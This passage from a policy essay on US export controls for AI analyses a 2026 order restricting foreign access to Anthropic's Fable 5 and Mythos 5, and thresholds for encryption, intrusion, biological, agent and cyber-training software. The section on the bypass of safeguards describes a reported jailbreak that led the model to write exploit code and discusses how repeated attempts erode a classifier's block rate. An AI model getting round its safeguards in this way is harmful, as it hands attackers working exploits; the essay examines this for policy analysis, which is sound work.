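The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The government could correctly reply that a customer in any country might pass the model's answers to someone in China, but the same argument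 would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any sensitive online service.

The power to impose interim controls fits better because it isn't tied to particular countries. But "interim" suggests a temporary measure while officials write a proper control, whereas Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice".

The government could also have used sanctions law. The Treasury already uses its sanctions powers to restrict some cloud services for Russia, as Harvard Law Review notes, but Congress has barred it from using those powers against "informational materials". The Treasury also has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

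### What the controlled item was

Export law covers a model only if it counts as software or technology, which depends on what officials mean by "model". Three days after the first letter, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considered the possible meanings in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and thought that the weights fit export law best. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, including some of the researchers it might need to fix the safeguards.

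Rozenshtein also suggested that the model's answers might count as technology. If software for cyberattacks is on the control list, an answer that explains how to write it could be information "necessary" to develop a listed item. This would support controlling certain answers, but it is a weak basis for withholding a whole model that people also use to write contracts and fix spreadsheets, unless the developer can't reliably block the dangerous answers. Lutnick's letter named the models and didn't mention particular answers.

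The remaining possibility is that the running model is itself the controlled item. Mayer Brown believes Commerce had never taken this position before. The definition of technology in US regulations includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before Claude existed. The law would also require the model to be necessary for some other item, and Lutnick didn't name one.

### Whether use over a network is an export

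Fable 5 users send questions and get answers, while the weights stay on a server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions ever since, and the opinions were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote about the order.

Under the deemed export rule, which covers foreigners inside the United States, the government has to show a "release" of technology or source code. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in 2016 that a release must reveal the technology, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. The rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work. A Fable 5 customer doesn't even get object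 code, because the program never reaches the customer's computer.

The government's best answer is that a rival could use network access for distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. If enough access lets a rival rebuild part of the model, access transfers something close to technology. Officials may have had this in mind. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. But distillation takes a great many questions, so the risk would justify a limit on volume or a ban on known rivals, but doesn't explain why a Canadian programmer would need a licence to ask one question.

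In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The bill supports that reading but doesn't prove it, since Congress sometimes writes down a power that an agency already claims. When BIS restricted remote computing in November, it attached the licence requirement to the chips in the data centre, according to National Law Review. Because chips are physical goods that are shipped, BIS had less need to argue that the service itself was an export.

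Under the government's theory, letting a customer use Fable 5 releases the model to that customer. Letting hundreds of millions of people use it would then look rather like publication, and published software is exempt. Harvard Law Review calls the exemption a "plausible out" for Anthropic. That defense would probably have failed because users had no copy they could pass on, but the same fact makes it hard to say that Anthropic had released the model to them.

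### What the bypass of safeguards showed

The government never published its reasons, so the fullest account of its case comes from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Rozenshtein reports Sacks as saying that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government showed officials a "jailbreak" of Fable 5, a way around its safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the control only after the company refused.

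Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order. The company described a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and said the model had found a few minor flaws that were already known. It argued that withdrawing a model over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases by the leading developers if the same standard applied to everyone.

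Anthropic later acknowledged that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. But every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Withholding Fable 5 from a user in China would therefore not have denied them that ability.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. Its post gives no details of how it prompted the weaker models, and a flaw is easier to find with a hint about where to look. Still, the government has published nothing that contradicts the results. If the threshold was an ability that other available models lack, the reported bypass doesn't seem to have reached it.

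Officials could reasonably have worried that a narrow bypass might be a sign that a wider one was possible. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, and only the safeguards kept this ability from Fable 5's users. Testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, though Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find one. Restricting models whenever a universal jailbreak is conceivable would mean restricting every advanced model, while waiting for a demonstration would have left Fable 5 unrestricted. Lutnick did not indicate in his letter where between these two standards the government had drawn its line.

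Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. At a 99% block rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts with one technique are unlikely to be independent, and Anthropic watches for repeated misuse. It also expects anything that gets through to be too vague to help an attacker. But a threshold based only on the percentage of requests blocked would be a poor one, because it ignores how many times an attacker tries and what they gain. The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did.

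Hoefer writes that the government left open whether to restrict a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do, or to restrict any model with a sensitive ability, however common. The first approach corresponds to the lower bound that Goodman and colleagues used for computers. The second is easier to apply because officials don't need to know what every other model can do, and Hoefer thinks agencies may drift towards it for that reason. He also defends it with the serious argument that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. That argument is much stronger for weights than for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off.

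### The Legion lawsuit

An Anthropic customer sued the government in Washington on 23 June to have the order set aside, as CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports. The customer, Legion LegalTech, is a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers. It had built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. It also planned to ask the judge to block the order temporarily while the case proceeded. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

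Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), under other statutes. It also invoked the protection for informational materials. Part of the harm it described was that a small company that loses the best model for a few weeks may never catch up with its competitors.

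Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then voluntarily dropped the case (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). The court therefore did not rule on whether a model is technology or whether using one is an export. The same could easily happen again, because a letter can do most of its damage before a court has time to hear the arguments.

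### What has followed

On 26 June, the day of the second letter, OpenAI released its new model, which DW identifies as GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did so at the government's request, and described this as a short-term step while the two worked out a "repeatable process" for future releases. OpenAI agreed without an is-informed letter, perhaps because it had just seen the effect of one.

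Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. "Approve" suggests that the model passed a test, but he didn't publish one. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials can test both before wide release.

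Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first measure. A scale like this could help officials decide when a failed safeguard is an emergency, but not which weights need a licence, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

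The June order never appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. In November BIS removed entry 4E091, its one published threshold for weights, and none of the changes Holland & Knight highlights in that rule is a new entry for models. Mayer Brown had suggested that BIS could use the temporary 0Y521 category to publish the technical parameters that worried it. Without such an entry, a developer has no published threshold to check its next model against.

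### Speed and predictability

The letter took effect within hours, three days after the models came out. The rule BIS issued in November had taken far longer. A draft had gone to the White House for review in February and come back in March. If the jailbreak had been universal, a rule nine months later would have been useless. When the developer hosts the model, a quick order also makes some sense even on weak evidence, because officials can stop access, test the claim and restore access if the claim is wrong. That is roughly what happened in June. A letter controlling weights would have to arrive before the developer sent or published them.

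The order made export controls much less predictable, largely because Lutnick specified no technical threshold. OpenAI could not tell whether GPT-5.5, which had produced the same demonstration, might be restricted next. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models, but outsiders had no standard by which to judge whether that was fair. Some suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order and linked it to his department's dispute with the company. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had committed "unlawful retaliation" when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). That case involved another department and another law, so it doesn't prove why Commerce acted. Still, a published threshold would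 have made the suspicion easier to answer.

The order also affected US allies. The UK AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), so the order interrupted some of the testing that might have settled the dispute. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that if the US could switch models off overnight, this would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them. Foreign businesses can plan around a known limit, but they can protect themselves against an unexplained letter only by keeping another supplier ready.

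Commerce could act almost as fast and be more predictable. It could send the letter at once but state which ability worries it, which other models it compared, and what would satisfy it. The restriction could lapse after perhaps 30 days unless BIS had published a threshold. If Lutnick had written in June that the concern was an attack no other available model could produce, Anthropic could have answered with its tests of weaker models, and government testers could have checked those tests within days.

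## Setting a threshold for specialised software

A weapons programme may also want specialised software to use alongside a general model, such as a tool that designs proteins or one that lets the model attack a network by itself. A threshold for this software is hard to write because software has no physical properties, such as range or weight, to measure, and its makers can change it quickly. Governments have tried defining the threshold by a number, by a list of features that the software must combine, and by the purpose its makers intended.

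### Encryption and key length

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of binary digits, or bits. If the method is sound, an eavesdropper has to try the possible keys one by one, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2^40) possible values, and a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 (2^16) times as long to find.

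Until 1996 the US government regulated most encryption as a munition. According to Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005), the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, made a deal in 1992 with the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security. Products using approved methods with keys of up to 40 bits would get faster export approval. A personal computer of the time could find such a key in about a month, so the limit let companies sell encryption that an intelligence agency could probably break.

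The limit then rose in steps, which Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* sets out in detail:

| Date | What companies could export more freely |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Keys of up to 40 bits |
| October 1996 | 56 bits, if the maker promised to add "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain the key |
| September 1998 | 56 bits without that promise, after one government review |
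| December 1998 | Mass-market products of up to 64 bits, under a Wassenaar agreement |
| January 2000 | Any length, after a review, for most buyers outside government |

The US relaxations of 1998 and 2000 did not extend to countries that the United States regarded as sponsors of terrorism.

The limit failed to separate military from civilian products. As Diffie and Landau point out, encryption good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message. The limit also weakened security inside the United States, because companies didn't want to make one version for Americans and a weaker one for everybody else. It failed to control free software, too. Philip Zimmermann's email program PGP used keys far longer than the limit, and a grand jury investigated him for over a year before dropping the case. MIT Press printed the program's source code in a typeface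 that a scanner could easily read, and the government did not object.

Extending a missile's range requires a bigger rocket, but lengthening an encryption key costs almost nothing, so customers had no reason to accept short keys. A numerical limit on software probably works only if exceeding it is expensive, which is one reason to base the limit on training compute.

Under the rules of January 2000, officials mostly judged encryption exports by the type of product and the buyer instead of by key length. Widely sold retail products could be exported easily, while sales to foreign governments and products for protecting national communications networks stayed under tighter control. Encryption is still on the control list, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) dropped some reporting requirements.

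### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program online and sued the government over the licence he needed to do so. A federal court in California held that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed, two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher described Bernstein's code as "text intended for human understanding, albeit in a specialized language", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

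The panel found that the encryption licensing rules were a "prior restraint", because people needed official permission before they could speak. Such a scheme can be lawful if the restraint lasts for a fixed time, the courts can review it quickly, and the government has to go to court and prove its case. These rules had no firm deadline for settling disputes and gave refused applicants no judicial review. The dissenting judge thought that exporting source code was closer to conduct than to speech, because most people use the code to protect their messages rather than to discuss ideas.

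The ruling stopped being a precedent that September, when the Ninth Circuit (1999) withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The new encryption rules came out before the rehearing, and in February 2000 the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case. Commerce had told him that he needed licences to post encryption programs on his website, but not to export a textbook chapter that contained code. A district court ruled against him in 1998 because it considered source code "inherently functional". The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in April 2000 and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the rules, and left open whether national security could outweigh the speech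 if the government showed that the harm was real and that the rule would directly reduce it.

Neither appeals court dealt with anything like model weights. Nobody can read a trillion weights as a text, so a developer would find it harder to argue that the weights express ideas to other people. An AI program's source code is much more like Bernstein's. A government requirement to get a license before publishing such code would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it set firm deadlines and gave applicants quick access to a court.

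### Four features of an image program

In January 2020 BIS controlled a kind of program that helps people find objects in satellite and aerial images. The program trains a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network widely used to recognise images. The rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), applied only to a program that did all of the following:

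- gave the user a graphical screen for picking out examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house, along with counterexamples
- adjusted the examples of the object to a common scale, colour and rotation
- trained the network to detect the object from the examples and counterexamples
- used the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its "rotational pattern".

The program also had to be "specially designed" for training such a network on this material. The law firm Paul Hastings took this to exclude software that was merely capable of such training. Exporters needed a licence to send covered software to any country except Canada. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020) called the rule the first dual-use control explicitly for a kind of AI software.

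A test that covers only software with every listed feature excludes most ordinary products, but it is also easy to avoid. A program that does the same work from typed commands is not covered, because it has no graphical interface. A trained network sold by itself is not covered either, although a military buyer may care more about the finished detector than about the program that trained it. The rule also left out the technology needed to develop the software.

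The wording could also cover the wrong products, because BIS didn't define its terms. Akin Gump asked whether "geospatial" covered a car's laser sensor, crop monitoring, or a phone video with location data. If matching a "rotational pattern" just means recognising an object from different angles, most image-recognition software may do it.

Officials could make such a test harder to escape by requiring most of the features instead of all of them. Suppose that each of four features appears in 90% of the programs that worry officials and in 20% of ordinary ones, and that the features are independent. The two tests would then catch these shares:

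| Test | Worrying programs caught | Ordinary programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| All four features | 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% | 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.2% |
| Any three of the four | 95% | 2.7% |

The looser test catches far more of the worrying programs, and a developer would have to remove two features to avoid it. It also requires licences for about 17 times as many ordinary programs as the stricter test, which is tolerable in a market with a few dozen products but not in one with thousands.

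### The temporary list

BIS put the image software on a temporary list called the 0Y521 series, which it created in 2012 for items that no existing entry covers. A letter for the type of item replaces the Y, so software is listed as 0D521. Commerce can add an item if the Defense and State departments agree that it may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies a control. According to Akin Gump, officials usually learn of such items when a company asks how to classify a new product. That may be why the four features seem to describe one particular program.

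An entry lasts for one year. BIS can extend it twice, a year at a time, if the United States has proposed the control to the relevant multilateral regime. After three years it lapses unless the head of BIS decides that keeping it is in the national interest. BIS has to publish any extension. When an entry lapses, the item becomes "EAR99", the category for goods and software that are under US jurisdiction but not on the control list. Most exports in that category need no licence.

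The United States made its proposal to Wassenaar within the first year, but the members did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time to consider it in 2021. BIS extended the control both times, the second time until 6 January 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement*, 2022).

The control appears to have expired on 6 January 2023, the date given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* for the software to become EAR99. A copy of the supplement checked in June 2026 shows no amendment after the 2022 extension. The entry is still printed there, but so is one for an epoxy whose date passed in 2016, so entries can stay in print long after they cease to have effect. An exporter who reads only the description could easily think the software still needs a licence.

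The three-year limit keeps a hasty control from lasting indefinitely. But it also makes a US control depend on agreement among governments, including Russia's, unless an official is willing to defend keeping the control unilaterally.

### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members agreed on controls aimed at commercial spyware, which companies were selling to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" roughly as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and to either take or change data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside. The controls covered systems and programs specially designed for the "generation, operation or delivery" of intrusion software or for communicating with it, and technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself.

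The Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) proposed to bring this into US law in May 2015. Security researchers objected at once, because they break into systems in order to get them repaired. Much of the trouble came from three parts of the text:

- *The definition.* Symantec, FireEye and other security companies said that it covered their own protective products, which also "hook" into a system and modify its code, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*.
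- *"Generation".* A tool that automatically produces test attacks generates intrusion software, whether the user is a criminal or the company that owns the network.
- *"Technology for the development".* This covered explanations of how to exploit a flaw, including the working demonstrations that researchers send to software makers to prove that the flaw exists.

The last of these also triggered the deemed export rule. The law firm Wiggin and Dana explained that an American would usually have needed a licence to share such know-how with a foreign person, which could include a colleague at the next desk. More than a hundred members of Congress signed a letter against the proposal. The Washington Times (2015) reported that by the end of July Commerce was planning a new version. The United States later went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the text.

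The members fixed the control in December 2017. They changed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", which describes more precisely what a spyware operator does. They exempted software that only installs updates with the permission of the system's owner or administrator. They also exempted technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", meaning exchanges with those responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with an attack.

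These exemptions work because they depend on who receives the information and for what purpose, rather than on telling good exploits from bad ones by their code. They still do not cover two academics who discuss an unpublished technique without contacting the software's maker. BIS adopted the revised control in October 2021, together with a licence exception for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports that covers much legitimate trade.

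### Biological design tools

A biological design tool is a model that proposes new proteins or genetic sequences. Most such tools would have been below the threshold in entry 4E091.

Governments already control one related kind of software, programs for machines that assemble DNA and similar molecules. The Australia Group agreed to cover these programs in 2021, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added them as entry 2D352. A program needs a licence only if it is designed for a listed machine and can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data, according to International Trade Insights. BIS (2020) worried that somebody could use such a program to make a pathogen without obtaining a controlled sample. According to Mondaq, BIS also controlled the technology for developing these programs, and that technology could include proprietary algorithms.

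The entry is fairly clear because it is tied to a listed machine, but it leaves out a tool that only produces a sequence file, even though the user can send that file to a separate program that runs the machine. In January 2025 BIS placed controls on some laboratory instruments, partly because their data could help to train design tools.

One option is a compute threshold for biological models. The October 2023 executive order required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23 operations. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which comes to

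*6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations*

That is 22 times the reporting threshold, yet the developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data. The threshold would have flagged a model whose developers had tried to avoid the danger. An export control set at the same level would not have applied to the model anyway, because its weights are public.

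A combination of features might do better. Officials could require a licence for a sequence design tool if:

(a) its developer trained it on a substantial amount of data about pathogens or toxins on the Australia Group's list,

(b) the user can ask it for changes that would make a pathogen more harmful or harder to treat, and

(c) in tests with harmless stand-ins, it does this clearly better than any published tool.

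| Product | (a) | (b) | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes for detergents | No | No | No |
| Antibodies against a listed virus | Yes | No | No |
| Vaccines that anticipate a virus's evolution | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it also meets (c) |
| Viral carriers for gene therapy | No | Possibly | No |

The threshold would wrongly catch the vaccine tool, which has an ordinary use, because vaccine designers need to predict the same changes that an attacker might want. Officials could exempt transfers to vaccine makers in Australia Group countries. The 2017 exemptions also depend on the recipient. The threshold would wrongly clear the gene therapy tool, because a buyer could add the missing pathogen data after the sale. Testers would therefore have to train a tool further on relevant data before clearing it, as they would with a general model's weights.

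### Agent software

Agent software lets a model act as well as answer questions. It passes the model's instructions to tools such as a web browser or a command line, returns the results, and prompts the model for the next step. The same software can help a model book a flight or break into a server. Much of this software is published source code, which the regulations do not cover, so a control could reach only private versions.

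A threshold based on how many steps the agent may take without approval would fail as key length did, because the user can change that number in a settings file. A threshold based on the software's purpose would miss general coding agents. Their makers design them for ordinary programming, but a buyer with a capable model may need to add only a page of instructions to use one for attacks.

A more useful criterion would cover agent software specially designed to make a model find flaws in other people's systems, use those flaws to break in, and move on to further machines without a person approving each step. The criterion would exclude coding assistants that look for mistakes in the user's own program and scanners that only report flaws. But it would still cover products for penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to attack its network and report the weaknesses.

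Officials could exempt products that work only with the permission of the network's owner. An attacker can tick a box to claim permission, so the product should verify it, for instance by requiring the owner to place a code on the network first. This would work well for a hosted service, but a customer who receives the source code can delete the check.

Testers also need to measure how much the agent software contributes by testing the same model on the same simulated network with the private software and with the best published software. They would have to repeat the comparison for new models, because a stronger model may depend less on the software.

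### Training environments for cyberattacks

A training environment is a set of simulated systems on which a model practises. For offensive cyber work, a scoring program checks whether each attack succeeded, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make successful attacks more likely. The environment is closer to factory equipment than to a weapon, because it does not itself attack anyone. It is one part of a training recipe, but it is easy to sell separately.

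The Wassenaar text on "generation" probably doesn't cover a training environment. Such an environment helps to produce a model, which may then write intrusion software, so the link is less direct than with a program that produces intrusion software itself.

A test based on whether software is intended for training would also be unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute uses simulated networks to measure what models can do, but a developer could train a model on the same networks by using the scores to update its weights. Training usually requires more tasks than evaluation does. OpenAI built one of its tests of Astra from 20 flaws, while teaching a model general skills will probably take hundreds or thousands of tasks.

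Officials could therefore require a licence to export collections of more than, say, 500 attack tasks that a program can score automatically and that involve real software still in wide use. If each task takes an engineer two days to prepare, 20 tasks take 40 working days and 500 take 1,000, or more than four years' work for one person. Unlike a longer encryption key, a larger collection is expensive to produce. A seller could split a collection into batches to stay under the threshold, so officials would have to count everything that one buyer receives within a year. They would also have to revise the threshold if models became good at writing the tasks.

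The threshold would exclude most student hacking contests because they use invented or outdated programs. A company that sells realistic exercises for training security staff could exceed 500 tasks and need a licence, even if it intended them only for people, because a buyer could use agent software to connect a model to them. The threshold would also cover defenders who want a model to find flaws before attackers do. Exemptions for government testing institutes and for the makers of the software under attack would help with some of these cases.

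The number of tasks does not measure their quality, and 50 difficult tasks might teach a model more than 500 easy ones. Testers could assess quality by training a small open-weight model on the collection and measuring how much it improved at attacks it had not practised. That would take days of computing instead of months of trials with people, though a small model might fail to learn from tasks that a larger one could use.

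## Setting a threshold for training know-how

Officials can count the attack tasks in a training recipe, which they can't do for most of its other ingredients. Those range from methods any student can look up to skills only a few engineers have. A single threshold for the whole recipe would treat all the ingredients alike, so it helps to look at them separately.

### The parts of a recipe

| Part | Published? | How people pass it on | What its absence costs |
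|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Methods partly, the final mixture seldom | Datasets and filtering code | Perhaps 3 times the compute |
| Architecture | Mostly | Papers and code | Under 2 times the compute for most single changes |
| Settings and scaling rules | Rules mostly, exact settings less often | Papers and configuration files | 3.7 times the compute for one well-known error |
| Reinforcement-learning methods | Mostly since early 2025, but not the tasks | Code and task collections | Perhaps 10 times the compute |
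| Engineering of large clusters | Partly | Code, manuals and people | Idle chips and interrupted runs |
| Judgement about failing runs | Hardly at all | People | Wasted runs and delay |

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured some of the compute figures themselves in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and took the rest from other research. They consider the figure for data very uncertain and cite one study's claim of a tenfold gain from a better dataset. The figure for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program scores its attempts, is an estimate of what developers gained by moving to models that reason step by step. Those models also cost more to run.

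Developers use a scaling rule to decide how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule that favoured larger models, and in 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Later work traced the error in the 2020 rule partly to the small size of the models studied. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer still following that rule at the scale of 2023 would have needed 3.7 times as much compute. Although the rule was public, finding the error took experience with larger models.

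Cluster engineering matters because large clusters often break down. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. A team that took 90 minutes to recover from each interruption would lose about half its computing time.

Judgement is closest to the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi found in weapons laboratories. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer, the design behind most language models, with an older training method and large batches of data. But they cite other researchers who found settings at which the older method works almost as well as the newer one. Those settings would fit on a page, but finding them takes experience that is much harder to write down.

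### What a recipe could be "required" for

The "required" test applies only to technology for a listed item. When BIS removed entry 4E091 in November 2026, it left no general-purpose model or weights on its list, so a recipe for training such a model cannot meet the test, however valuable it is. The design of an AI chip that exceeds the limits in entry 3A090, however, can be technology for a listed product.

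Restoring 4E091 would not solve the problem, because that entry covered model weights but not training know-how. BIS would have to write another entry for the technology. A compute threshold would also be the wrong kind for know-how. A developer that can train a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations needs about 1% more chip time to reach 10^26, but no new technique. Better algorithms would help a developer stay below the threshold, because they produce an equally good model with less compute.

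Cluster engineering is the only part of training know-how that there is a good case for calling "required" under a compute threshold. A company that can run at most 2,000 H100s together, at 40% of their rated speed, would need four years to reach 10^26 operations, so knowing how to run 30,000 would in practice take it past the threshold.

For the other parts, officials would need a threshold based on what the model can do. Suppose BIS controls the weights of any model that can complete a certain harmful task, and published methods produce such a model at 10^26 operations. An American company has two secret techniques. Its data-selection method has the same effect as tripling a developer's compute, and its reinforcement-learning method has the same effect as doubling it. The table rates the models four foreign developers could train by the compute that published methods would need to produce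 them. Each unit is 10^25 operations, so the threshold is 10.

| Developer's own compute | Published methods | With the data technique | With the learning method | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 |

The developer with 1 unit can't reach the threshold even with both techniques. The one with 2 units needs both, the one with 5 needs only one, and the one with 10 needs neither. Whether a technique is "required" therefore depends on how much compute the recipient has, which the legal definition doesn't mention. BIS could deal with this by naming a standard recipient, such as a developer with as much compute as a Chinese company can lawfully get. A company that rents just under the 12 million units allowed without a licence would have about 1 unit a year.

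The techniques may also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined improvements they had tested one by one, the total gain was 7.9 times, compared with the 21.7 times they would have got by multiplying the separate gains. If the two secret techniques together had the effect of only four times as much compute, the developer with 2 units would reach only 8, and neither technique would be "required" for it.

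### Whether the techniques work without the compute

The table is based on the assumption that a technique multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. They trained small versions of both, with at most 29 million parameters, and measured the compute each needed to predict text equally well.

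At the smallest scale, all the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, whereas most other improvements gave about the same benefit at every size. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for 2023, they estimated gains of 352 times from the switch to early Transformers, 3.7 from the corrected scaling rule and 2.6 from everything else:

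*352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400*

If future discoveries follow the same pattern, a stolen technique will help a state with a large cluster far more than it helps a small group. Controls on training techniques would then do more to preserve a lead over a well-equipped rival than to stop a beginner. Exporters would also struggle to classify a new technique, because one that looks unimportant in a small test might prove decisive in a large run.

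The estimate depends on a very long extrapolation from tiny models, so a small error in the slope of the trend would change it substantially. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, where evidence from small projects looks quite different.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and an outline of the training method. Within days, researchers at Berkeley spent less than $30 using a similar method to teach a model with 3 billion parameters to search for and check answers to a number puzzle. A team led from Stanford then trained an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, on 1,000 worked solutions written by another company's model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics.

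These projects were cheap partly because other companies had already paid to train the base models. By the usual formula, training Qwen2.5-32B on 18 trillion tokens took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. The Stanford team used 7 chip-hours, or about 10^19 operations at 40% of rated speed, so the base model took roughly 350,000 times as much compute. The Berkeley researchers also found that a model with half a billion parameters only guessed at the puzzle.

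DeepSeek's results suggest that reinforcement learning works better on a stronger base model. It brought the company's largest model to 71% on a mathematics competition, but a model with 32 billion parameters reached only 47%. A recipe for reinforcement learning can therefore be very useful to someone with few chips, as long as they can get good weights. Otherwise, they still have to pay for the large training run that produces such weights.

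### Help with a forbidden use

Even without a threshold, BIS can restrict know-how if the exporter knows of a forbidden use. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS (2025) issued a policy on training AI models. The policy concerns customers headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. When someone knows that a model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, three activities may need a licence:

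- supplying advanced chips to a data centre or other company that will use them to train the model for such a customer
- transferring chips that are already abroad to someone who will use them for that training
- support, contract work or employment by a US person that may assist the training.

The third covers training know-how. An American engineer who explains how to rescue a failing training run may need a licence even if she sends no file and every method she describes is public. The policy sets no minimum compute, so it could apply to a small biological model as well as a very large one. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that the underlying catch-all controls cover "any item", so sending unpublished training methods as a file may need a licence too.

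Under this policy, the same engineer could help a Beijing company train an ordinary chatbot without a licence, unless she knew of a forbidden use. That is a large gap if the government wants to preserve a general lead in AI, because most training know-how is not specific to one purpose. Even so, the law firm Miller & Chevalier thinks the policy could be broader than the earlier control on weights. The firm says BIS has put data centres on notice about Chinese customers, which may make it easier to argue that a provider "knew". BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List, its list of restricted parties, for such training even if they broke no US rule.

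### The Ding case

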